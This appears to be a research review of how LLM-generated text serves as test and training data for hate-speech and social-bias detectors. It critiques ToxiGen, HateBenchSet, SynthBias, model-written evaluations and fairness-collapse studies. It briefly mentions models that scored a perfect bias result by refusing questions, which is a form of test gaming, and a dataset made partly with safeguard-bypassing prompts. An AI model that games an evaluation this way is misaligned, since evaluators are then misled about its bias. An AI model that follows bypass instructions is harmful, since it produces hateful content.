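Training improved both detectors on all three human-written sets, despite the noisy labels. Hartvigsen and colleagues report gains of 7 to 19 points, which is correct for HateBERT, but the other detector gained only 5 to 9. After training, both score nearly perfectly on the generated test set, which greatly overstates how well they handle human-written text.

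Steering also made the test unfair to HateBERT. Before training, the two detectors tied at 0.57 on the full rated test set. HateBERT led 0.72 to 0.65 on the unsteered sentences but trailed 0.44 to 0.59 on the steered ones, which were chosen to exploit its weaknesses. The other detector shares only some of those weaknesses. A test built this way is useful for finding one detector's faults but not for ranking it against others.

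ToxiGen's list of groups also limits what it can test. Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately left out dominant groups, such as white and heterosexual people. The list also has no age groups or castes, so a high score can't show that a detector recognises ageism. Its entries for Chinese and Mexican people overlap with those for Asian and Latino people.

### Generator style in HateBenchSet

HateBenchSet, one of the benchmarks used to test the *PersonaHate* detectors, shows how much a score can depend on which model wrote the test. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built it in *HATEBENCH* by sending six prompts about each of 34 groups to six models, once with the models' normal safeguards and once with instructions meant to bypass them. Three of the authors labelled the answers. With refusals removed, the set contains 3,641 hateful and 4,197 non-hateful texts.

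They then ran eight detectors on the texts. Each F1 score below is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts. The first column is calculated from the paper's scores for each detector.

| Writer | Average of eight detectors | Perspective API | OpenAI Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 87.0% | 88.5% | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| Baichuan2 | 86.3% | 85.5% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
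| GPT-3.5 | 81.7% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Dolly2 | 77.0% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 78.7% |
| OPT | 69.6% | 71.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 62.1% | 65.8% | 82.4% |
| People | 62.0% | 67.9% | 63.2% | 74.2% |

The same three people labelled all the generated texts under one definition, so the 22-point range among the six models reflects what the models wrote and how they wrote it, not differences in definition.

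Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, often to emphasise praise, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective's accuracy on non-hateful texts fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4, while TweetHate's fell by less than two points. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer models, but much of Perspective's drop comes from profane compliments and has little to do with subtler hate. A team choosing between the two detectors would pick Perspective if it tested them on GPT-3.5's texts, but TweetHate if it used GPT-4's.

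Whether people or a language model wrote the test text can change which group a detector seems to protect worst. On human-written text, Perspective had a higher F1 for texts about gay people (80.4%) than for texts about straight people (75.7%). On generated text, it had a lower F1 for texts about gay people (66.7%) than for texts about straight people (83.4%).

The bypass instructions are another source of artificial style. They were used to generate 91% of the hateful texts but only about half of the non-hateful ones. A detector trained on part of HateBenchSet and tested on the rest could therefore score well partly by recognising the style of a model told to ignore its safeguards.

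### Generated text and label definitions

Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 85.3% on HateBenchSet and 55.5% on the human-written Measuring Hate Speech corpus (MHS). Generated text is unlikely to be 30 points easier to classify, given the other scores that Zhang and colleagues report for *PersonaHate*.

| Detector | HateBenchSet (generated) | HateXplain (human) | Davidson (human) | MHS (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
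| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3% | 79.9% | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7% | 71.7% | 90.8% | 68.8% |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4% | 72.4% | 82.3% | 66.7% |
| Detoxify | 75.4% | 63.5% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Average | 80.7% | 71.9% | 80.6% | 65.7% |

On average, the detectors did as well on Davidson's human-written tweets as on generated text. Llama Guard's scores differ by 24 points across the three human-written sets, far more than the 5 points between HateBenchSet and HateXplain. Because people wrote all three sets, the 24-point difference can't be due to whether a person or a model wrote the text.

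Label definitions are a more likely cause. HateBenchSet follows the United Nations definition of hate speech and has yes-or-no labels. MHS gives each comment a continuous severity score, and researchers must choose the threshold above which a comment counts as hateful. If they lower it, many mildly hostile comments are labeled hateful, and a detector with a stricter definition misses them. Its F1 falls even though neither the text nor the detector has changed.

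The share of hateful texts in a test set also affects F1. On HateBenchSet, Llama Guard caught 80.6% of the hateful texts with a precision of 91.1%, which means it wrongly flagged about 7% of the non-hateful ones. If it made errors at the same rates on a set where only 10% of the texts were hateful, its precision would drop to 57% and its F1 to 67%.

Shen and colleagues also used MHS for their human-written texts, so the bottom row of their table has the same weakness. To isolate the effect of generated text, a team would have to mix generated and human-written texts about the same groups, with equal proportions of hateful and non-hateful texts, and have the same people label them without knowing which were generated. Until a team does this, the differences between generators in HateBenchSet are better evidence about style than the 30-point gap is.

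Choosing a detector based on a single benchmark is risky. Llama Guard ranked first of the four detectors on HateBenchSet and last on MHS, while Detoxify did the reverse.

### SynthBias: a generated test that is broader than its predecessor

Generated text can also be more varied than the human-made test it replaces, particularly if that test came from templates. WinoBias (2018) measures whether stereotypes about jobs affect how a language model interprets a pronoun. In a sentence about a physician who praises a nurse for "his" quick response, the pronoun should refer to the nurse, but a biased model may choose the physician. WinoBias has 3,168 sentences, and only four mention both a nurse and a physician.

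Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, used GPT-4o to build a larger version called SynthBias. They paired jobs held mostly by men with jobs held mostly by women, asked for at least ten sentences per pair, and made a second copy of each sentence with the pronoun's gender swapped. After automatic filters removed malformed sentences, between four and ten people judged whether each remaining sentence made sense and which person the pronoun could refer to. The final set has 31,756 sentences. In 17,624, the pronoun clearly refers to one person, and in the other 14,132 it could refer to either.

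| Measure | WinoBias | SynthBias |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3,168 | 31,756 |
| Different words | 2,012 | 5,321 |
| Standard deviation of word frequency | 142 | 1,122 |
| Standard deviation of embedding distances | 0.0819 | 0.0847 |
| Silhouette score (lower means less clustered) | 0.074 | 0.053 |

Wang and colleagues interpret every row as evidence of greater diversity, but some of these measures are weak. Larger datasets nearly always contain more distinct words. The standard deviation of word frequency depends even more on size. Copying every WinoBias sentence ten times would raise it from 142 to 1,422, well above the figure for SynthBias. The embedding distances hardly differ, and their standard deviation measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. A comparison of equal-sized samples would have been more convincing. Still, free-form sentences about hundreds of job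 pairs almost certainly describe more situations than a fixed set of templates.

SynthBias was also harder. Llama-3-70B interpreted 96.8% of the clear WinoBias sentences correctly but only 86.4% of those in SynthBias. To measure fairness, the team compared how a model handles the two versions of a sentence:

fairness = 1 − ½ × |D(her) − D(his)|

D is the model's certainty, from 0 to 1, with a minus sign if its answer is wrong. Falcon-40B answered correctly whether one sentence about a nurse used "her" or "his", but D was 0.897 with "her" and 0 with "his". The fairness score was therefore 0.55, while a measure that counted only right and wrong answers would have shown no bias.

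On the ambiguous sentences, where D is the certainty, Llama-3-70B fell from third of ten models on WinoBias to eighth on SynthBias, although its score only went from 0.67 to 0.63. The models in third to tenth place on WinoBias were all within 0.054 of one another, so small changes can reorder them.

The new sentences cover a wider range of situations but test for the same kind of bias. SynthBias uses the same 40 occupations as WinoBias, takes its stereotypes from American employment statistics and includes only male and female pronouns. It can reveal more about how a model links gender to American jobs, but it does not test for bias involving religion or disability.

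### SCOPE: many prompts from 1,508 sentence pairs

*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 241,280 prompts for testing whether a language model treats groups differently. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the group, such as questions about how "ease of employment" affects men and how it affects women. Each pair is written to ask a question, request a recommendation, give a direction or seek clarification. The dataset covers nine types of bias, 1,438 topics and 1,536 group labels.

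The prompts all derive from CrowS-Pairs, an American collection of 1,508 sentence pairs. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged group, and two authors checked the results by hand. GPT-4o mini then wrote the prompts. This gives 160 prompts for every original pair, but no topics that CrowS-Pairs lacked. The prompts also keep the CrowS-Pairs balance of bias categories, with 34% about race and 4% about disability.

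The number of group labels probably overstates the coverage. Sexual orientation alone has 87 labels, and many are likely different names for the same few groups. The total number of prompts is also unclear. Parziale and colleagues describe ten prompts per group for each topic and purpose, which would give 120,640 prompts, exactly half the reported total. They may have generated twice as many as they describe or counted single prompts as pairs.

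SCOPE reports no measure of diversity and describes no human check of the finished prompts. Its trial run used Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten pairs of prompts, five in each of two settings. The answers to the two prompts in a pair shared only some of their words, which the paper calls a possible sign of unequal treatment. But a model can word its answer differently each time it receives the same prompt, and the paper doesn't measure this variation. SCOPE's clearest advance over CrowS-Pairs is that it contains questions and requests like those people send to chatbots, while CrowS-Pairs contains only statements.

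### Testing a model on text from its own family

Most evidence on whether a test favours the model that generated it, or related models, comes from tasks other than social bias.

Xu and colleagues' translation experiments separate the effect of writing a test from the effect of scoring it. They measured how many places higher each of three models ranked on its own test than on tests from the other two. When a model only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, its advantage was 0.12 places for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4. When the model also scored the translations, the advantage rose to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55 respectively. A team that has to test a model on texts it wrote should therefore at least use a different scorer.

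These figures are for languages with little training data. In an English chat task, Gemini and Claude had almost no advantage on their own tests. Circular testing may therefore be a greater danger for bias tests in smaller languages, where researchers also have the fewest human-written alternatives.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4-Turbo to generate versions of two human-written English reading tests. They kept only the questions that a reviewer found valid and that had a clear answer.

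| Model | Negation test, human | Negation test, generated | Number test, human | Number test, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On the negation test, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, overtaking Llama, which had led. The two largest gains on that test were by OpenAI models, as expected if models do better on questions written by a model from the same family. But GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained only three points. On the number test, the order of the models didn't change. The generated questions were clearly easier, but the evidence for a family advantage is mixed.

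Checking whether the questions were valid would not have revealed this problem. When Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers to compare the two sources, the researchers often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely. Annotators could similarly approve every sentence in a bias test made up of obvious stereotypes, even though the test is too easy.

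### Model-written evaluations

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. One set of 24,500 multiple-choice questions allows a direct comparison with human writers, because people wrote about a third of them and an early version of Anthropic's Claude wrote the rest. The questions cover 16 categories of risky tendencies, such as seeking power.

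*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a study from a 2024 research training programme, re-examined these questions. If the human-written and model-written questions measured the same tendency, a model should answer both sets similarly. But the share of risky answers differed between the sets by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

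The two sources also differed in content. A straight line through the embeddings separated the human-written power questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Both sources contained faults such as missing answer choices and wrong answer keys. When GPT-4o-mini graded the questions from 1 to 10, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The model-written questions were no worse by this measure, so the large differences in answers show that well-formed questions with the same label can measure different things.

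A newer model closed most of the gap, leaving 2 or 3 percentage points, but only after the researchers added topics extracted from the human-written questions to the prompts. They left these topics out of their final dataset because they considered the human-written questions too narrow to serve as a standard.

Haiku's result also shows that a test written by a model's own family doesn't always make that model look better. Haiku looked far worse on questions that an earlier Claude had written. PaLM 2 also did worst on the *SeeGULL Multilingual* questions, which came from its own output. *Silencer* (2025), which measures the same kind of bias in other tasks, reports that some models consistently do worse than expected on model-written tests.

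For social bias, the more basic problem is what a model leaves out of the test it writes. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warns that a model-written test may inherit the model's own social biases and skew the results in ways that are hard to untangle. A model that doesn't treat a certain remark as biased is unlikely to write a question about it, and a related model may miss the same bias. Both could then score well because the test doesn't cover that kind of remark.

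A model can also score well by not answering the questions. Anthropic reports that some of its models reached a perfect bias score of 0 this way on BBQ, a human-written test of stereotypes. Generated tests need to be checked for unanswered questions too, since safety training may lead a model to refuse anything that resembles an obvious stereotype.

Giving outside material to the model that writes the test may reduce these problems. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) describes tests that a model writes from documents chosen by the people who need the test. Model rankings on these tests had a rank correlation of 0.91 with rankings on human-written questions. The correlation for accuracy scores was lower, at 0.74, so such tests may be better for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail. These were tests of knowledge,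 where a document can supply the correct answer, but for a bias test people would still have to decide which answers are biased.

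## Generated text as training data for detectors

Training on ToxiGen improved detectors on three human-written datasets, while PersonaHate mainly helped detectors with little earlier training on hate speech. Neither result shows how generated text differs from the human writing it replaces. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) studied this difference by having language models rewrite real posts, training detectors on the rewritten posts and annotating 3,500 texts by hand.

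### Training on rewritten posts

The team took 35,242 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (MHS), about 26% of them hateful, and used 30,132 for training. They asked Llama-2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B to paraphrase each post. They chose paraphrasing because models often refuse to write hate speech from scratch, and a paraphrase should keep the original's subject while varying its words. Each paraphrase kept the label of its original, and a program removed near-copies and badly formatted answers.

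In some runs, the team used a classifier trained on the real posts to label each rewritten text, and discarded the text if this label differed from the original's.

They then trained the classifier RoBERTa-large on real posts, rewritten posts or both. They tested it on held-out MHS posts, on 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled for offensive language, and on HateCheck, a set of 3,727 short cases written to expose detectors' weaknesses. The scores below are for Mixtral's texts and are F1 averaged over the two labels.

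| Training data | MHS | Tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 81.1% | 50.7% | 38.6% |
| Rewritten posts | 75.4% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Rewritten posts, filtered | 80.2% | 52.5% | 36.4% |
| Real and rewritten posts | 81.1% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Real and rewritten posts, filtered | 81.3% | 52.7% | 45.5% |

Replacing the real posts with rewritten ones lowered performance by 5.7 points on MHS but raised it by 18 points on the tweets and 28 on HateCheck. Adding the rewritten posts to the real ones did not lower performance on MHS, and it kept about half of the gain on the tweets and most of the gain on HateCheck.

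Casula and colleagues suggest that the rewriting added lexical variety. Researchers often collect hate speech by searching for keywords, so a detector trained on real posts can learn to rely on those keywords, and rewriting removes many of them.

Wrong labels could also explain part of the gain. Many rewritten posts were no longer hateful but kept the label "hateful", which would teach a detector to flag milder text. This would help on the tweets, where the label covers offensive language in general. The filter removed most of the mislabeled posts and nearly all of the gain, but it also removed much of the new vocabulary, so the result fits both explanations. A test could separate them by lowering the threshold of the detector trained on real posts until it flags as many texts as the other detector, then comparing their errors.

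### What the rewriting changed

Two annotators with expertise in hate speech and generated text read 500 texts, 125 of them real, without knowing the proportion. They recognised 87% of Llama's texts as generated, 90% of Mistral's and 92% of Mixtral's. Their overall accuracy of 88% implies that they recognised about 83% of the real texts, so they weren't labelling everything as generated.

Only 1% to 2% of the texts were ungrammatical, so grammar rarely revealed that they were generated, but the models wrote too formally and politely. One model rewrote a crude demand to stop some "queer feminist" talk as a request that began "kindly halt this conduct". Annotators had found PersonaHate's texts much more convincing, but those annotators may have had less practice at spotting generated text.

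The same two people then labelled 3,000 rewritten posts, half of them from hateful originals, using the MHS guidelines. Almost half of the posts changed label, mostly from hateful to not hateful. Some of these were refusals or descriptions of the original post, which made up 14% of Llama's output, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's. In most other cases, the model had removed the hate. The automatic filter gave a similar result, rejecting about nine in ten of the Mixtral texts labelled hateful.

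A smaller number of posts became hateful. In one, the writer sarcastically mocked the idea that brown people who defend their homes are "barbaric", and the model rewrote this as a sincere opinion. The rate of label changes is somewhat uncertain because the annotators didn't relabel the original posts, so some apparent changes may be disagreements with the people who labelled MHS.

More than a third of the rewritten posts no longer mentioned the group the original was about. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell most, and mentions of religion and disability fell less. Casula and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models most careful about the most common targets of hate. Of the posts that originally mentioned several kinds of identity, such as race and gender, over half mentioned one or none after rewriting. A team that had balanced the groups in its original data would therefore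 have to count them again after rewriting.

The words most typical of hate also changed. For hate about sexuality, they were mainly slurs and swearwords in the real posts. In Mixtral's versions they included "homosexual", "person" and "individuals", and no slur remained among the most typical words for any group. A detector trained on such text could learn to treat neutral words for a group as signs of hate, the same fault that ToxiGen was meant to correct.

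### Adding examples for each target group

Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether generated text helps when real examples are scarce. They drew 1,000 posts from MHS and expanded them to as many as 31,000 using several methods. The simplest was to repeat the posts. Another, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random.

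They also generated new posts with four small language models. They either fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 posts or showed it three examples, with or without naming a target group, for 16 combinations in all. A classifier trained on the 1,000 posts removed texts that didn't seem to fit their intended label.

The table gives the F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five samples of 1,000 posts. The "Generated" column is for the language model T5 with three examples and no named group, the setup with the best overall score without EDA. The last column combines EDA with posts from a fine-tuned T5 that received the name of the group.

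| Target | Real posts only | Repeated | EDA | Generated | EDA and generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.5% | 65.2% | 68.7% | 66.6% | 69.5% |
| Race | 69.6% | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Origin | 49.7% | 56.8% | 58.2% | 55.9% | 59.6% |
| Sexuality | 75.6% | 78.7% | 80.6% | 79.3% | 81.5% |
| Religion | 48.5% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 62.8% |
| Disability | 69.8% | 73.2% | 79.9% | 77.4% | 80.8% |
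| Age | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% |

The combined method raised the score for religion by 14.3 points, but repeating the same posts had already raised it by 8.6. EDA did better than all 16 kinds of generated text for every target except age, and used a fraction of the computation. Adding generated posts to EDA raised scores by a further 0.7 to 2.7 points, again for every target except age.

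Annotators read a sample of the T5 posts behind the "Generated" column and found none of them realistic. The posts still improved the detector for every group, so the gain can't have come from believable new examples of hate. The posts may have helped much as EDA's random edits do, by making the detector less dependent on exact wording.

The results for generation are better on HateCheck. When detectors were trained with both EDA and posts from a fine-tuned OPT model that was given group names, F1 for hate against immigrants was 52.9%, compared with 42.0% for EDA alone and 10.9% for the real posts. For hate against disabled people, the figures were 53.3%, 46.3% and 11.3%. When OPT wasn't given group names, F1 for both groups was lower than with EDA alone. However, the combination with group names was the only one of the 16 that beat EDA for every group, and its scores varied widely between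 runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 18 points.

All four generators were small and are now old. Casula and Tonelli called the benefit of generated text unreliable in their work on offensive language, *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023). In a later paper, *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), they again report that simpler methods can improve classification more than language models do.

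### Why subjective tasks are harder

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, examined whether generated training data works less well when a label depends on personal judgement. They chose ten tasks, from sorting news by topic to recognising humour, and ranked them by subjectivity using pairwise comparisons from 54 crowd workers. None of the tasks was about social bias, but bias is also hard to agree on, as KoSBi's annotators showed.

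For each label, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 3,000 texts from instructions alone and another 3,000 after seeing a few real examples. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on these texts and on the same number of real ones, then tested every classifier on real text. The table gives the average F1 loss for one classifier, BERT, compared with training it on real data. All the figures except 27.4 are calculated from the scores for each task.

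| Tasks | Instructions only | With real examples |
|---|---|---|
| Four least subjective | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |
| Six most subjective | 27.4 points | 10.8 points |

The generated texts were less varied than the real ones, and the gap was larger for subjective tasks. The difference was clearest in the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, which near-copies directly reduce. Similarly, in most tasks, classifiers trained on generated text did better on individual texts whose labels people agreed on. This trend was usually weaker for classifiers trained on real text.

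Subjectivity may not explain the whole loss. On humour, a classifier trained on real text scored 97.0%, although people given the same kind of texts agreed little more than by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06). The classifier was probably using clues other than how funny a text is, such as the style of the jokes' source. GPT-3.5's texts would lack those clues, so part of the 41-point loss on humour may come from how the dataset was built. Irony was an exception, as training on texts written from real examples scored 9.3 points higher than training on real data.

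The more useful finding for bias detection is that real examples cut the loss on subjective tasks by more than half, even though the classifiers trained only on generated text.

### IBM's detector and the use-mention problem

Generated text can also target a specific fault in a detector. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a social-bias detector that IBM trained on four human-curated datasets. The detector flagged far too many harmless texts. The team first blamed the long, evasive style of the chatbot answers that the detector was checking, then found that it couldn't distinguish text that expresses bias from text that only mentions it.

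A writer uses a stereotype by asserting it, as in "All Muslims are terrorists", and mentions it by referring to it without endorsing it, for example to call it harmful. Llama 2 often generated answers that repeated an offensive claim after the words "not accurate to say", and the detector flagged these answers. A moderation system with the same fault would delete posts that argue against hate.

IBM's team built their training data in three steps:

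1. Mixtral generated a taxonomy of about 50 biases under more than ten broad topics. It included some that datasets often neglect, such as prejudice against people with several partners.
2. For each bias, they repeatedly asked Mixtral for pairs containing one biased and one unbiased statement on the same subject.
3. They removed duplicates, which reduced nearly a million pairs to just over 300,000 individual texts.

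Only about 15% of the individual statements were kept, even though the prompts covered about 50 subjects and asked for diverse examples. Generation took about a day, so discarding the rest wasted little time.

The pairs teach a detector that the same group can appear in both biased and harmless text. They are less precise as examples of mentioning a stereotype without endorsing it. For example, one biased statement calls pagans superficial and materialistic, while its partner says that pagans have different values and priorities and never mentions the stereotype. Many unbiased statements also contain words such as "some" and "may", so a detector could learn to treat hedged wording as a sign of unbiased text and miss prejudice that is politely hedged.

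The team trained a new detector on the generated texts. They also tried a cascade, which labels a text biased only if the original detector flags it and the new one then does too. They tested the new detector and the cascade on 5,198 hateful statements, each paired with a reply that counters it.

| Detector | Harmless replies flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, human-curated data | 82.4% | 5.0% |
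| New, generated data | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade of both | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.8% | 16.6% |

The new detector alone achieved most of the improvement and missed slightly fewer hateful statements than the original. The cascade lowered the false alarm rate by another 3.9 percentage points but doubled the misses. On a smaller test of 180 texts, the cascade's miss rate was 33.3%, compared with 18.9% for the original detector, which is hard to reconcile with the team's claim that the drawback was minimal.

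Suppose a forum has 100 biased comments and 300 that mention a stereotype in order to reject it. At these rates, the original detector would flag 95 of the biased comments and 247 of the others. The new one would flag 96 and 110, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong. The test contained no ordinary harmless text, so these figures don't show how often either detector would flag such text.

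### Prompted models and the need for training data

Llama Guard, which has about 65 times as many parameters as IBM's detectors, handled the replies much better. On the 180-text test, GPT-4 with only a prompt flagged 8.9% of the harmless texts and missed 20.0% of the hateful ones, and both error rates were lower than the cascade's. These results raise the question of whether anyone still needs to collect training data.

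In the benchmark by Majumdar and colleagues, the best fine-tuned model, DeBERTa-v2-XL, reached an F1 of 93.8%, five points above Llama-3.1-70B with ten examples in its prompt. This lead is less impressive when the results are split by dataset.

| Test data | Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| RedditBias (Reddit comments) | 79.9% | 85.2% |
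| *StereoSet* (crowd-written) | 75.8% | 77.2% |
| ToxiGen (generated) | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| BBQ (templates) | 73.7% | 94.7% |
| BEC-Pro (templates) | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| WinoBias, first part (templates) | 41.6% | 91.8% |

DeBERTa's large gains were on sentences made from templates. It trained on other sentences from the same datasets, so it could learn their fixed frames and labelling rules. Its perfect score on BEC-Pro suggests that it did. On text that people wrote freely, the gap was about zero to five points.

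Prompted models did better on bias against several groups at once. Llama's miss rate for texts about both gender and race was within 9 points of its rate for texts about either one alone, while the gap for DeBERTa was 31 points. Language models remove many of these combined mentions when they rewrite text, so training on rewritten text could make this weakness worse.

The prompted models also needed labelled data. For each text, the benchmark's software picked the most similar labelled examples from the training set and put them in the prompt. Without examples, Llama's F1 fell by about five points, to 83.4%, and the model identified the exact set of targeted groups in 28% of texts, compared with 65% when given ten examples.

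Fine-tuned detectors tend to lose their advantage when the definition of hate changes. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group. A small decision tree then classified the text from the answers. Fine-tuned detectors usually scored higher on the dataset they were trained on, but the checklist held up better on other datasets. The tree still has to learn from labelled texts how to combine the ten answers for a particular dataset.

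More training data can make a detector worse. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, reports that fine-tuning open models on hate speech from social media reduced false alarms but lowered performance in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. People wrote these posts, so generated text did not cause the drop.

Majumdar and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. In the PersonaHate tests, however, a small detector trained only on generated text came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Small detectors are also still faster. At the speeds in the benchmark, RoBERTa-base would take about 15 days to check 100 million texts one at a time, and Llama-3.1-70B would take almost two years. A strong prompted model is the better choice for a few thousand difficult texts, but there is still good reason to train a small detector for screening a whole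 platform or training corpus.

### When generated examples help

Correcting one known error takes little generated text. IBM's team also trained a detector on a single round of generation, about 1,000 examples. It flagged 43.3% of the harmless replies, so the single round achieved about 85% of the reduction in false flags that the full generated set did. However, it missed more hateful statements, at 9.4%. The team could target the examples so precisely because they had first read the detector's mistakes.

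The ratio of generated to real text matters. When IBM's team added the same small set of examples to their four human-curated datasets, the detector still flagged 70.6% of the harmless replies, probably because the older data far outnumbered the new. Casula and colleagues used roughly equal amounts of real and rewritten text, and their detector improved on unfamiliar data without losing accuracy on familiar data. A cascade can also keep a small correction from being outweighed.

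When a group has few real examples, repeating them or editing them at random takes almost no effort, so generated text is worth using only if it works better. Even then, someone has to check which group each text is about. In Casula and Tonelli's sample, excluding the setup that produced only nonsense, just 36% to 66% of the posts matched the group named in the prompt. At those rates, 1,000 posts requested about older people might contain as few as 360 that mention age.

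## Objections to synthetic data in fairness research

There may be good reasons not to use a generated dataset even if it has a high yield and improves a detector's scores. Critics argue that training on generated text makes models treat groups less equally, that it lets researchers claim diversity without involving the people concerned, and that models represent minority opinions badly.

### Fairness collapse

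When developers train a language model repeatedly on its own output, it tends to lose rare content and drift from the text people write. Researchers call this model collapse. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether such training also increases gender bias.

They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 300,000 English biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They cut every occupation to the size of the smallest, which left 27,752 biographies, or about 990 per occupation. This balanced the occupations but not the numbers of men and women within them.

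The team first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on these human-written biographies. In each of five further rounds, the latest version wrote new biographies and the team trained on those. In the seeded setting, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In the few-shot setting, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written ones about people in the same occupation. The team tried each setting in two ways, either training the same model further or starting every round from an earlier version.

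To measure bias, they gave the model human-written biographies from outside the training set and had it choose between two occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation c:

gap(c) = share of men in c labelled correctly − share of women in c labelled correctly

If the model recognises 90% of male attorneys and 60% of female ones, the gap is 30 points. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap across the 28 occupations, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. In the table, "Start" is the model after its first training on human text.

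| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not reported |
| Seeded, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

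The gap was above its starting level in all 20 results for generated text and below it in all four for human text. In the few-shot setting with the same model, the gap nearly returned to its starting level, but this was hardly an improvement, because the model's accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72% and its score on MMLU was 25%. MMLU is a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so that score is no better than guessing.

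The amount of change varied widely between occupations. These are the gaps for the seeded setting with the same model. A minus sign means the model recognised women more often.

| Occupation | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 20.5 | 39.9 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Professor | 21.7 | 23.3 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Nurse | −8.8 | −7.0 | −25.4 | −42.8 |
| Filmmaker | −2.6 | −10.2 | −20.8 | −28.7 |
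| Physician | 14.8 | 29.0 | 43.7 | 11.8 |
| Interior designer | −30.1 | −30.8 | −49.3 | −20.7 |

Between the start and round 5, the gap widened in 20 occupations, narrowed in seven and stayed at zero for photographers. The changes for attorneys and nurses follow familiar stereotypes, since the alternative answers were paralegal and physician. But these changes depend on the setup. When the team restarted the model each round, the attorney gap shrank to 12.4 points, and the nurse gap went from −49.4 in round 4 to −11.7 in round 5. Fewer than one in ten of the nurses in the test data are men, so the nurse gap is calculated from a small number of men.

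Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before the usual signs of collapse appear. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6. However, they measured it on each round's training text, so the generated biographies may have become easier to predict. They also cite a growing difference in the probability the model assigns to men's and women's biographies, but that difference grew almost as much with human text.

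The comparison of MMLU scores is more convincing. After four further rounds, the model's score had fallen from 42.1% to 34.6% with human text and to 33.8% with seeded text, so it had lost about the same amount of general ability in both cases. The gender gap, however, was 12.6 points with human text and 20.4 points with seeded text.

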